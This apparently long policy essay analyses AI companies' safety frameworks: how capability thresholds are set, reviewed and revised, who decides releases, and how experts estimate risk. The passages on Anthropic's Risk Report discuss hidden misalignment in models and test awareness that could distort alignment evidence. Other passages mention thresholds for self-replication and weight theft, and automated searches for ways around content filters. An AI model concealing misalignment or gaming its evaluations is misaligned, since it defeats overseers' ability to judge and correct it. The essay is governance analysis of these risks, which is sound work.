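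Later events fit this account. Less than nine months after dropping the pause, Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI-accelerated research had been met. The old policy would have required at least a documented safety case at that point, but Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" after the declaration.

This is weak evidence, though, because Anthropic's models had improved a great deal by then and a company selling shares has legal reasons to be frank with investors. Another remedy for the incentive problem is to keep the burdensome consequence and let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

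#### How critics received the change

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credited Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argued that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In a follow-up post, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because it rests on flexible arguments and Anthropic can change it at any time.

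Williams and Freund were also negative at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

They still thought the public had lost something, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious and could have prompted others to act. A report that called the risk unacceptable and then justified a release would not get the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adopting Anthropic's new transparency measures. They suggested firmer commitments that would place little burden on Anthropic, such as minimum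 staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability level.

A promise to pause can do some good beforehand, even if the company would probably break it. Anthropic never paused, but it says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers for dangerous content, because staff treated them as a requirement for launching models.

In November 2026, Anthropic chose to delay pre-training its next model. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay came from the company's judgment, and the old rule had never produced one.

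However, outsiders cannot easily check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The blog also found that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed in October that the company had recently decided to delay pre-training a new model for "more than a month". Its author believes that something was moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume.

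Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, now wants a law close to what the company promised in its old policy. WPXI reports that he called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise, since a law would also bind its American rivals.

### Who can reject a risk report?

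Anthropic replaced the trigger with published arguments. Every three to six months, it issues a Risk Report that serves as a safety case for its public models and for any internal models that pose significant extra risk. In it, the company describes the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the protections in place, then assesses the overall risk and explains why it is going ahead.

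Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through eight main claims that the risk from misaligned models is acceptable. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Each line of evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

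Four moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong one if they are independent enough. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 20% and each piece halves the odds. Four independent pieces would cut the chance to 1.5%, but if all four shared a weakness and together counted as only one piece, the chance would be 11%. A model that recognizes tests could distort several kinds of evidence at once, and the report lists this kind of awareness among its limitations. Two experts could accept every piece of evidence and still disagree about the conclusion, and a score would not resolve their disagreement.

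Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to commission an outside review only if a report covered a "highly capable" model and the public version was significantly redacted. Reviewers would read the full or nearly full report and judge whether the redactions changed its conclusions. No model met the condition in February, but Anthropic began trial reviews anyway.

METR has since publicly questioned parts of Anthropic's February and August reports, which shows that a reviewer can disagree in public. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's November review, but METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. However, the review process Anthropic announced gives outsiders access and a public platform but doesn't let them stop a release.

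The company can reject its own case. Amodei writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed that it could build AI safely. Thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong. He also worries that companies acting in bad faith could easily game any legal requirement to publish risk reports.

Regulators may not help much either. California requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, but a prosecutor would find it much easier to prove that a company ignored a fixed score than that its argument was not "strong". Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so regulators may enforce that framework rather than its voluntary policy.

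Anthropic's public safety goals are easier to check than its arguments because they have deadlines. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, due by January 1, 2027, to find ways around the company's chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties on its biological weapons filters that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete on October 6. Outsiders can see that it beat the deadline, but Anthropic chose the comparison and judged the result.

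A company could make its safety arguments easier to reject by stating in advance what would defeat each claim. For example, the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities might be defeated if a reviewer showed that a model had concealed one. The company could also promise that, if a claim were defeated, it would not expand the model's use until the reviewer accepted a revised case. The company's response to the reviewer's verdict would then be fixed, but reaching the verdict would still take judgment.

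Such a promise would have to cover undecided reviewers, who are likely to be common. Both METR's researchers and Anthropic's own were significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence METR saw at Anthropic. If a miss really is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, an undecided reviewer should count as a rejection.

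## Who sets the thresholds and how experts are consulted

An outside reviewer's rejection matters only if somebody has to act on it. For now, companies hold nearly all the power to act. Their executives set the thresholds, judge whether a model has crossed one and decide whether to release it.

### Who decides inside the companies

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and recommends what to do. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board can reverse that decision.

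OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lets the advisory group, executives and several senior officers propose changes to the risk tiers, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI then presents important changes "for oversight" to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which provides its models in the EU. The framework doesn't require either to approve them. OpenAI "may" also consult outside experts, so a tier could change without their advice.

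Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which acts as an outside check on the company, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, so it cannot pick a friendly reviewer on its own.

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do, or what remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Assess models, recommend safeguards, propose new tiers | Overrule the chief executive |
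| OpenAI's board | Reverse a decision about a model | Unclear whether it must approve new tiers |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Request outside reviews, approve reviewers, approve reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Its review powers don't include blocking a release |

At Google, as GovAI's reviewer complained, it is unclear who could block a release.

Employees are another check, since they may know that a test was weak or that a manager ignored its result. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting breaches of its framework, which added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Such a policy helps only if the framework is clear enough for staff to tell what counts as a breach.

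### What the law leaves to companies

California and New York leave developers to set the level of AI ability at which they must act. California's attorney general can seek penalties from large developers that don't follow their own published frameworks. The state can therefore punish a company more easily for breaking the company's own rule than for writing a lax one, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

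The EU's code of practice goes further by requiring signatories to define risk tiers and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework shows how a company can meet these demands while keeping most of its discretion. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI still considers exploratory. To accept a risk, the company compares the model with the tiers, allows a safety margin and writes down its reasons, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them. It doesn't publish the size of the margin, and it decides whether a model has reached a tier by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

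Unlike California officials, the European Commission can use the AI Act to require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, and to restrict or recall the model. It could therefore overrule a company's judgment about a particular model even though the company wrote the threshold.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order reportedly uses a classified benchmarking process to determine which models it covers. This moves the decision from companies to the government, but it also keeps the threshold secret from the people it is meant to protect.

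### Companies, governments and the people at risk

The main argument for taking these decisions away from companies is that other people bear most of the risk. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that private companies must not decide alone what is "safe enough". They point out that food and drug manufacturers don't have the last word on whether their own products are safe. A drug company may run the trials, but a regulator decides whether the results justify selling the drug.

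Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, don't regard industry groups as independent, because leading developers provide nearly all their funding. They want governments, universities and civil society groups to help set thresholds as well as test models against them. Their own research center has proposed thresholds in eight areas, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, which the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't cover. Who sets the thresholds therefore affects which harms they cover, as well as how strict they are.

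Developers can reply that they understand the models best. They can test a model without its safeguards, and they learn about new abilities months before anyone else. A government agency that can't hire people with similar knowledge may set a threshold in the wrong place or copy whatever the companies suggest. Regulators can also come to depend on the industry they oversee, or change a threshold for political reasons.

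Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop discussed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a possible model. The panel compares many independent risk models and reports an overall view. But because it works by consensus, governments with an interest in low estimates have been able to press for them, and its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate was changing. An equivalent body for AI would face pressure from companies and from governments that want their own country's developers to win.

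Some participants preferred to divide the work. Developers would produce a basic model of the risks, and outside evaluators would use independent information to check, challenge or extend it. No organization could sell services to a developer and later audit that developer. Jackson and colleagues also suggest studying random assignment of evaluators, which would stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

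Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold. Setting it would be less demanding for a government than setting every threshold, because officials would need to know only what is clearly too dangerous. The minimum would include a shared measurement procedure. Companies now often rely on private tests, so outsiders can seldom check their thresholds.

Secrecy is harder to resolve. If the government classifies a threshold, developers can't plan for it, and neither they nor the public can challenge where it is set. But publishing every test would show potential attackers which steps matter most and let companies train their models to do well or badly on the tests. Jackson and colleagues report support for tiered disclosure, in which everyone sees the main conclusions but only trusted technical bodies see the sensitive details. Under this approach, the government could publish the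 abilities a classified benchmark measures, the reasons for its cut-off and a way to appeal, while keeping the questions secret.

### What 166 experts thought

Schuett and colleagues asked experts about these choices in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

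| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The last statement received the lowest rating of all 98, although it is close to current practice. Experts were also lukewarm about having governments set outer limits and companies choose their own thresholds within them, an arrangement similar to the minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds (1.54). They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to governments (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

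A panel's decisions depend on who picks its members and how it settles disagreements, so support for panels is less informative than it looks. Schuett and colleagues list a process for creating such panels as future work.

The experts disagreed most about whether to define any thresholds by training compute, whether a capability threshold should determine if a company pauses development, and whether open models need thresholds of their own. Several of the larger gaps were between people who worked in the private sector and everyone else:

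| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Open models should have separate thresholds | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Companies should tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

These gaps are probably based on few respondents. The survey's reported averages for this comparison are all multiples of 1/12 for the private sector and 1/33 for the others, which suggests groups of about 12 and 33. In a group of 12, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would move the average by a third of a point.

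Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive, not authoritative. They never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, so the survey may have implied that they are. Experts may also have interpreted some statements differently than the researchers intended. For instance, the researchers used "future-proof" to describe thresholds that people update often, but it could also mean thresholds that never need updating. The experts answered before OpenAI's current framework existed and before any company had declared a model Critical.

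### Turning expert judgment into numbers

The survey shows what experts think about thresholds in general. But to derive a threshold from a tolerable level of harm, a developer needs experts to estimate quantities that nobody has measured, such as the chance that a criminal group could write working ransomware using a particular model. Structured procedures for doing this are called expert elicitation, and the nuclear industry has used them for decades.

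*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, learn what the others think and then answer again.

The organizers begin by writing questions that everyone will understand in the same way, since a question like "Will AI help hackers?" is too vague to answer with a number. Murray and colleagues choose about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest task a model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate, for example, the probability that a crime group with full access to that model would complete one step of an attack.

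The experts' answers link test results to risk, so a developer can use them to set a threshold. As an invented example, suppose the experts put the group's chance of success at 5% with a model that can solve only the first task, 8% with one that can solve up to the second, 15% up to the third, 30% up to the fourth and 50% up to the fifth. If the developer can tolerate a 20% chance, the limit falls between the third and fourth tasks, and a cautious developer would set its threshold at the third. It can then test each new model on the tasks without consulting the experts again every time.

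Each expert first answers alone, so that nobody just follows the most senior person. Experts give their lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Murray and colleagues use this format because it reduces overconfidence.

The experts then discuss their answers and reasons, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, question the experts. The discussion may reveal that two people disagree about the facts, or only that one assumed the attackers had a larger budget. Afterward, the experts revise their estimates separately. They don't have to agree, and the organizers combine the revised estimates.

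Experts also need to be calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence should match how often they are right. If an expert gives 80% confidence ranges for ten questions with known answers, about eight of the ranges should contain the truth. If only three do, the ranges are too narrow. Murray and colleagues give participants simple exercises of this kind. But someone who is well calibrated on past events may not be well calibrated in forecasts about an AI-enabled catastrophe, and there are no past cases to check against.

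#### What happened when researchers tried it

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the method to estimate how much AI increases cyber risk. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, each expert was asked for 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. The two rounds took weeks or months.

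The experts' estimates of probabilities varied less than their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. The experts also disagreed more on harder benchmark tasks. This is a problem because the hardest tasks represent the future models for which developers most need to set thresholds in advance.

Recruiting people for all nine scenarios the researchers had modeled would have been very expensive, so they also asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were close to the human experts', but its quantity estimates were often much lower. Its answers were also less uncertain and produced a lower total risk. A company that replaced its experts with a model to save money might therefore get a lower estimate of risk, stated with more confidence. Jackson and colleagues raise the further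 problem that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they are supposed to measure.

Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures to make decisions. They published them so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

Panels can be much larger than nine people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, involved 272 international experts. But a large panel may include few people who can answer a given question. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that useful estimates require someone who knows both the field, such as virology, and how AI is developing, and that such people are rare.

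### Averaging experts who disagree

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a new model has crossed a biological threshold at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The developer could take the ordinary, or arithmetic, average:

*(0.1 + 1 + 10) ÷ 3 = 3.7%*

It could also take the geometric average, which multiplies the three estimates and finds the cube root:

*(0.1 × 1 × 10)^(1/3) = 1%*

If missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as adding safeguards needlessly, the developer should add them when the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 2%. The same expert estimates have an arithmetic average above that level and a geometric average below it, so the decision depends on which average the developer uses.

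Whether the arithmetic or geometric average is better depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them is right and nobody knows which, the arithmetic average gives the correct overall chance. If all three have made rough guesses at the same number, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric average is probably closer to the truth. A developer will rarely know which case applies.

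The two methods also respond differently to one extreme opinion:

| Experts' estimates | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 0.2% |

A very worried expert has a large effect on the arithmetic average of a panel's risk estimates, while a very dismissive one has a large effect on the geometric average. A company that picks its own panel and uses the geometric average can therefore lower the result a great deal by adding one confident optimist. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric average zero.

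Murray and colleagues' cyber study gives each expert equal weight, which works like an arithmetic average. It also follows each expert's answers through the whole attack before combining them with the other experts', which can change the result considerably. Suppose an attack has two steps. One expert gives each step a 10% chance of success and another gives each step 90%. Averaging the experts' answers at each step gives 50% for both steps, so the attack has a 25% chance of success. Following each expert separately gives 1% and 81%, for an average of 41%. The first estimate is too low because it ignores that an expert who is optimistic about one step is optimistic about both.

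A developer that chooses how to combine the experts' estimates after seeing them can therefore pick the method that gives the result it wants. It should commit in advance to a method and a rule for selecting experts, and publish the individual estimates without the experts' names. For severe harms, the arithmetic average is the safer default, because one expert's very low estimate can't cancel out another's high one.

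Any average also hides disagreement. Three experts who all say 3.7% would produce the same arithmetic average as the three above, and the developer could act on that number. But if one expert says 10% and another 0.1%, the developer should find out what the first is worried about and, if possible, test for it before the release.

### Where public deliberation fits

Experts can estimate how likely a disaster is, but they have no special authority to decide what likelihood is acceptable. That depends on how people weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers, and on whether they think it fair to impose a risk on those who gain little. EPA made a similar distinction between the roles of its scientists and its managers.

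Newman and colleagues want multi-stakeholder deliberation to set the thresholds themselves. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were less enthusiastic about the public's role, giving public input an average rating of 0.66, compared with 1.43 for academic and research institutions. Some pointed out that most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask the public whether a score on a virology test is dangerous, but a weaker reason not to ask them whether a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research.

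The two kinds of question partly overlap. Organizers who ask experts only about deaths within a year have already decided that slower harms don't count, and those who ask only about ransomware have left out other kinds of attack. So the public would need a say in the list of harms before the experts start estimating.

An open invitation to comment is a poor way to give the public a say. The OECD ran one alongside the expert survey, and only 45 people responded, at least three of whom had also taken part in the survey. It might be better to select a few hundred people at random, let them question experts who disagree, and ask them what level of risk they would accept. This could take months, but the public's tolerance for disasters probably changes more slowly than AI models do, so nobody would have to repeat the exercise for each release.

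Jackson and colleagues warn that broad participation, though it can make a process more legitimate, makes agreement harder and gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure. Companies could, for example, lobby over which experts address the panel. Geography is a further difficulty. A panel of Americans could decide what risk Americans will accept from an American company's model, but an engineered pandemic would also reach countries with no seat on the panel.

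## Revising thresholds, and the charge that they follow the models

A threshold that experts and the public accept this year may need rewording next year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) calls itself a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its policy. Companies often have good reasons to revise, but a revision looks suspicious when a new model is close to the threshold, because the company usually knows that model's test scores before anyone else does.

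### Why thresholds change

Companies sometimes revise a threshold because they have reassessed the danger. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its original threshold for self-replication into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more testing and preparation but would no longer automatically trigger stricter protections. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought the abilities it originally described called for those protections.

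Tests also go out of date. In the same revision, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each one. New dangers can also require new thresholds, and in March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help state weapons programs.

The October 2024 revision also shows why outsiders are wary. Anthropic admitted it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the deadline to six months. It had not shown the sixfold safety buffer its policy called for, and dropped that requirement. Its reasons were sensible, since the short deadline had led to rushed testing and nobody could predict buffers reliably. But a company that merely found its rules inconvenient could have made the same changes and given the same reasons.

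### Tests for a principled revision

Outsiders can ask five questions about any revision:

- Did the company publish its reasons and a redline, a copy that marks every change? A good reason refers to something the company has learned since it wrote the old version.
- Did it judge its next model under the old wording as well as the new?
- Does the new wording catch more models or fewer?
- How soon after the change did the company release a model that the change affected?
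- Did someone outside the company, with nothing to gain from a release, approve the change?

The most informative test of a revised threshold is to judge the next model under both the old and new wordings. If the model crosses both thresholds or neither, the revision did not affect that release. If it crosses only the old one, the company has to defend the new wording on its merits.

The timing of a revision is, by itself, weak evidence that a company changed its policy to suit a model. If a company releases a major model every six weeks and revises its policy five times on dates unrelated to the releases, each revision has a one in three chance of falling in the two weeks before a release. The chance that at least one will is 87%. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026. Companies also read their rules most closely when they are about to apply them, so an honest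 company will find many of the flaws just before a release.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives outsiders a vote on revisions. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto them. The company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may not see a change until it is in force. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, OpenAI's leadership can revise its framework however it wants.

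| Date | Change | Effect | Release that followed | Record of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI removes Low, Medium and persuasion | Looser on persuasion, stricter on biology | o3, almost immediately | Change log |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | Looser | Claude Opus 4, 8 days later | Redline |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic drops its cyber category | Looser | Claude Mythos Preview, in April | No redline listed |
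| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic rewords its novel-weapons threshold | Mixed | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 14 days later | Redline |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite | No new thresholds yet | GPT-6 Astra, 16 days later | None yet |

### Anthropic's revisions

Until May 14, 2025, Anthropic's security standard for biological risk covered threats from all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded threats from all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time.

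Anthropic's reason, that jailbreaks were a more likely danger than theft by employees, applied just as well in October 2024, when the company decided which attackers the standard covered. The argument may justify the new rule, but it does not explain why Anthropic adopted the rule that week. Perhaps staff first checked their defenses against the standard then, and found either that it was stricter than the danger warranted or that they could not meet it. An outside report on whether Anthropic's security met the old standard on release day would have helped to settle the question.

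The capability threshold did not change. A company can loosen its rules by changing what it must do after a model crosses a threshold, and people who track only the thresholds will miss the change.

#### The missing cyber category

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it left cyberattacks out of the table of thresholds. It had never settled on a cyber threshold, so there is no earlier one to apply to later models. In its change log, Anthropic calls the new version a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a separate post, but does not mention cyberattacks. In its list of versions, it provides marked-up comparisons for four small updates but not for this one, so its largest revision was the hardest to check.

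In April, Mythos Preview became the first Anthropic model to complete the full simulated network attack. Anthropic may have expected this and removed a category that was about to matter. Or it may have given up on a threshold it did not know how to write, since it said in the same document that it could not give highly specific details in advance about its tests. Either way, a company that removes a danger from its list shortly before its models become much more capable in that area should say why.

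#### The novel-weapons threshold

The rewording of May 26, 2026 is easier to examine because both versions are public.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team |
| How much help | The model can "significantly help" | The model replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |
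| Baseline | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Two of these changes made the threshold stricter. The lower level of harm covers more weapons, and the 2023 baseline stops Anthropic from counting help from recent models as part of the background. But a model has to do far more to replace a leading specialist than to help a team significantly, and for the models of mid-2026 this probably outweighed the other changes.

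Anthropic said it changed the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". It had already said in April that the old wording, read literally, covered many existing models. This supports its claim that the wording was faulty, but it also means the company changed a threshold its models had arguably crossed.

Mythos 5 may well have crossed the old threshold. In June, Anthropic concluded that the model could materially increase expert teams' chances of success with novel biological weapons, which is hard to distinguish from "significantly" helping them. Anthropic could reply that those weapons might not do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the new threshold.

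The practical effect was small. In both versions, Anthropic's plan at this threshold was to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on specific threats. It added filters for frontier biology research to Fable 5 anyway. But it did not have to announce that a model had crossed its highest biological threshold, so the public may have lost a warning.

#### A narrower threshold for automated research

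On July 8, Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI tools restored it to normal. The tools would have doubled the pace from what it would have been without them, but under the new wording the threshold would not apply. Anthropic explained that it meant the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that progress in such a case might only continue at the same pace.

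This revision came in the same month as Claude Opus 5, and it can only reduce the number of cases that count. But Anthropic published a detailed reason for the change, which did not stop it from declaring the narrower threshold met in November. METR's autumn measurements showed progress speeding up, so the excluded case was probably irrelevant to that decision.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated each danger Low, Medium, High or Critical. According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, a model was suitable for use only if it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place.

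OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels in April 2025 because they were "not operationally involved" in its work. It is true that neither level required any action, but Medium had set how far OpenAI's safeguards had to reduce the risk. The new framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

Thezvi called this a large retreat from OpenAI's commitments but thought it changed little in practice, because OpenAI could release a High model with good enough safeguards under either version. He also regretted losing the four-level scale, which let outsiders see a model move from Low to Medium and ask how close it was to High. Now they learn only whether it has crossed a threshold.

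#### Persuasion

The 2023 framework also covered persuasion. A model was Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category because the revised framework covered only severe harm, measured in deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations, and that many of the challenges needed society-wide solutions.

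An AI campaign that swung a national election might kill nobody and cause no measurable financial damage, so OpenAI's definition would exclude it. Thezvi thought the exclusion rested on another of OpenAI's criteria, that a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. He objected that people might be unable to undo mass persuasion because the model had persuaded them not to. He also criticized OpenAI for dropping its category for "unknown unknowns", dangers not yet identified.

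Thirteen months later, in May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back as "harmful manipulation" in the framework it wrote for Californian and European regulators, though without risk tiers. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (July 2026) found little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime, and concluded that different parties now influenced the list of risks. The paper compares documents from four companies and argues that a risk tends to stay in a company's own framework if it is severe, the company can measure it, outsiders can audit it, and managing it does not put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

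OpenAI says its two frameworks serve different purposes and may define catastrophic risk differently, so a danger can reasonably appear in only one of them. This is a partial defense, but Google now has a threshold for harmful manipulation, so a company can write one.

#### Changes within the same document

OpenAI raised its Critical threshold for AI research in the same revision. In 2023, a model qualified if it could do AI research fully autonomously (for example, by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency), survive and replicate on its own, or steal its own weights despite OpenAI's security. The 2025 version requires a superhuman research scientist or a fivefold speedup lasting several months. Thezvi considered each of the old criteria well below the new threshold.

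By thezvi's account, OpenAI's biological thresholds became clearer and stronger, and its cyber thresholds stayed essentially the same. A company that wanted only to weaken its framework would hardly have tightened its most important weapons threshold. Still, he warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's change log because it was incomplete, and he worried that changes made just before the release of o3 showed that OpenAI's leaders could alter any requirement that got in their way.

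### OpenAI's rewrite and Google's tightening

OpenAI announced its next revision on August 18, 2026, eleven days after it said it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to connect its safeguards across training and release, and to suit more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite of a document that dated mostly from 2023, and reported that OpenAI insisted its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in.

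The timing looks bad, and a report about the team behind the framework added to the suspicion. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

OpenAI did not change its Critical threshold before applying it to Astra. On September 1, it repeated both of its 2025 conditions for Critical almost word for word and said that Astra met them. It released the model two days later with that rating. The changes it announced, such as stronger isolation and more monitoring during training, made the rules stricter. On the evidence so far, this is the clearest case of a company leaving a threshold in place as a model reached it.

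The weakness was in the safeguards, because OpenAI wrote its standard for them after training Astra. OpenAI described its new safety reviews on November 18 but does not appear to have published new thresholds by then. When it publishes them, it could show whether the change is principled by also publishing Astra's rating under the old and new thresholds. It has said it intends to involve outside organizations, which is less than giving them a vote.

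On April 17, 2026, Google DeepMind made its rules stricter by adding the tracked levels and raising its recommended security for misuse. A company has little reason to adopt stricter rules in bad faith, since they make releases harder. But Google had also loosened its rules earlier, when it dropped its threshold for self-replication.

### Do thresholds sit just above current models?

*If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, claims that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds and then weakened them as competition increased. METR also found capability thresholds in nine frameworks, but it did not count how many companies had weakened them. The records of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are more mixed than the piece suggests.

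Critics who say that thresholds follow the models can mean three things, and each needs different evidence. They may mean that a company writes a threshold too late to prepare for it, sets it above the point where the danger begins, or redefines it as a model approaches it.

#### Set late

If companies write thresholds too late, models will probably reach them before anyone has had time to build the safeguards. The table shows how long models took to reach five thresholds.

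| Threshold | Written | First treated as reached | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (High), current wording | April 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | 3 months |
| Anthropic, weapons help for novices | October 2024 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 7 months |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration of AI progress | March 2025, reworded in 2026 | November 2026 | 19 months |
| OpenAI, cyber (High) | December 2023, reworded in 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 26 months |
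| OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | December 2023, reworded in 2025 | Astra, September 2026 | 32 months |

Three months is very little time to build and test filters, though OpenAI had an earlier biological threshold to work from. OpenAI set its cyber thresholds early enough to have 32 months to decide what safeguards a Critical model would need, but it did most of that work in the last month.

The table also makes companies look slower to set thresholds than they are, because it includes only thresholds that models have reached. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology is missing because no model has reached it.

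#### Set high

A threshold is too high if models cause or enable serious harm while they are still below it. In December 2023, thezvi wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the Critical thresholds in OpenAI's first framework "seem too high". He made the same complaint in 2025 about the threshold for AI research. If a generation of progress takes four weeks and that pace must last three months, OpenAI will have built about three new generations before this criterion is met, which would have taken about 15 months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls the criterion a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier indicator, the superhuman research scientist, which thezvi also considers far too high.

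Thezvi also questioned the baseline for OpenAI's High threshold for AI research, which measures a model's help against how productive OpenAI's researchers were in 2024. He argued that with a 2021 baseline, which OpenAI uses for biology, its models would already have been very close to the threshold in April 2025. This is the best evidence that a company placed a threshold just ahead of its own models. But researchers in 2024 already used AI tools, so OpenAI could argue that the later baseline isolates the effect of new models.

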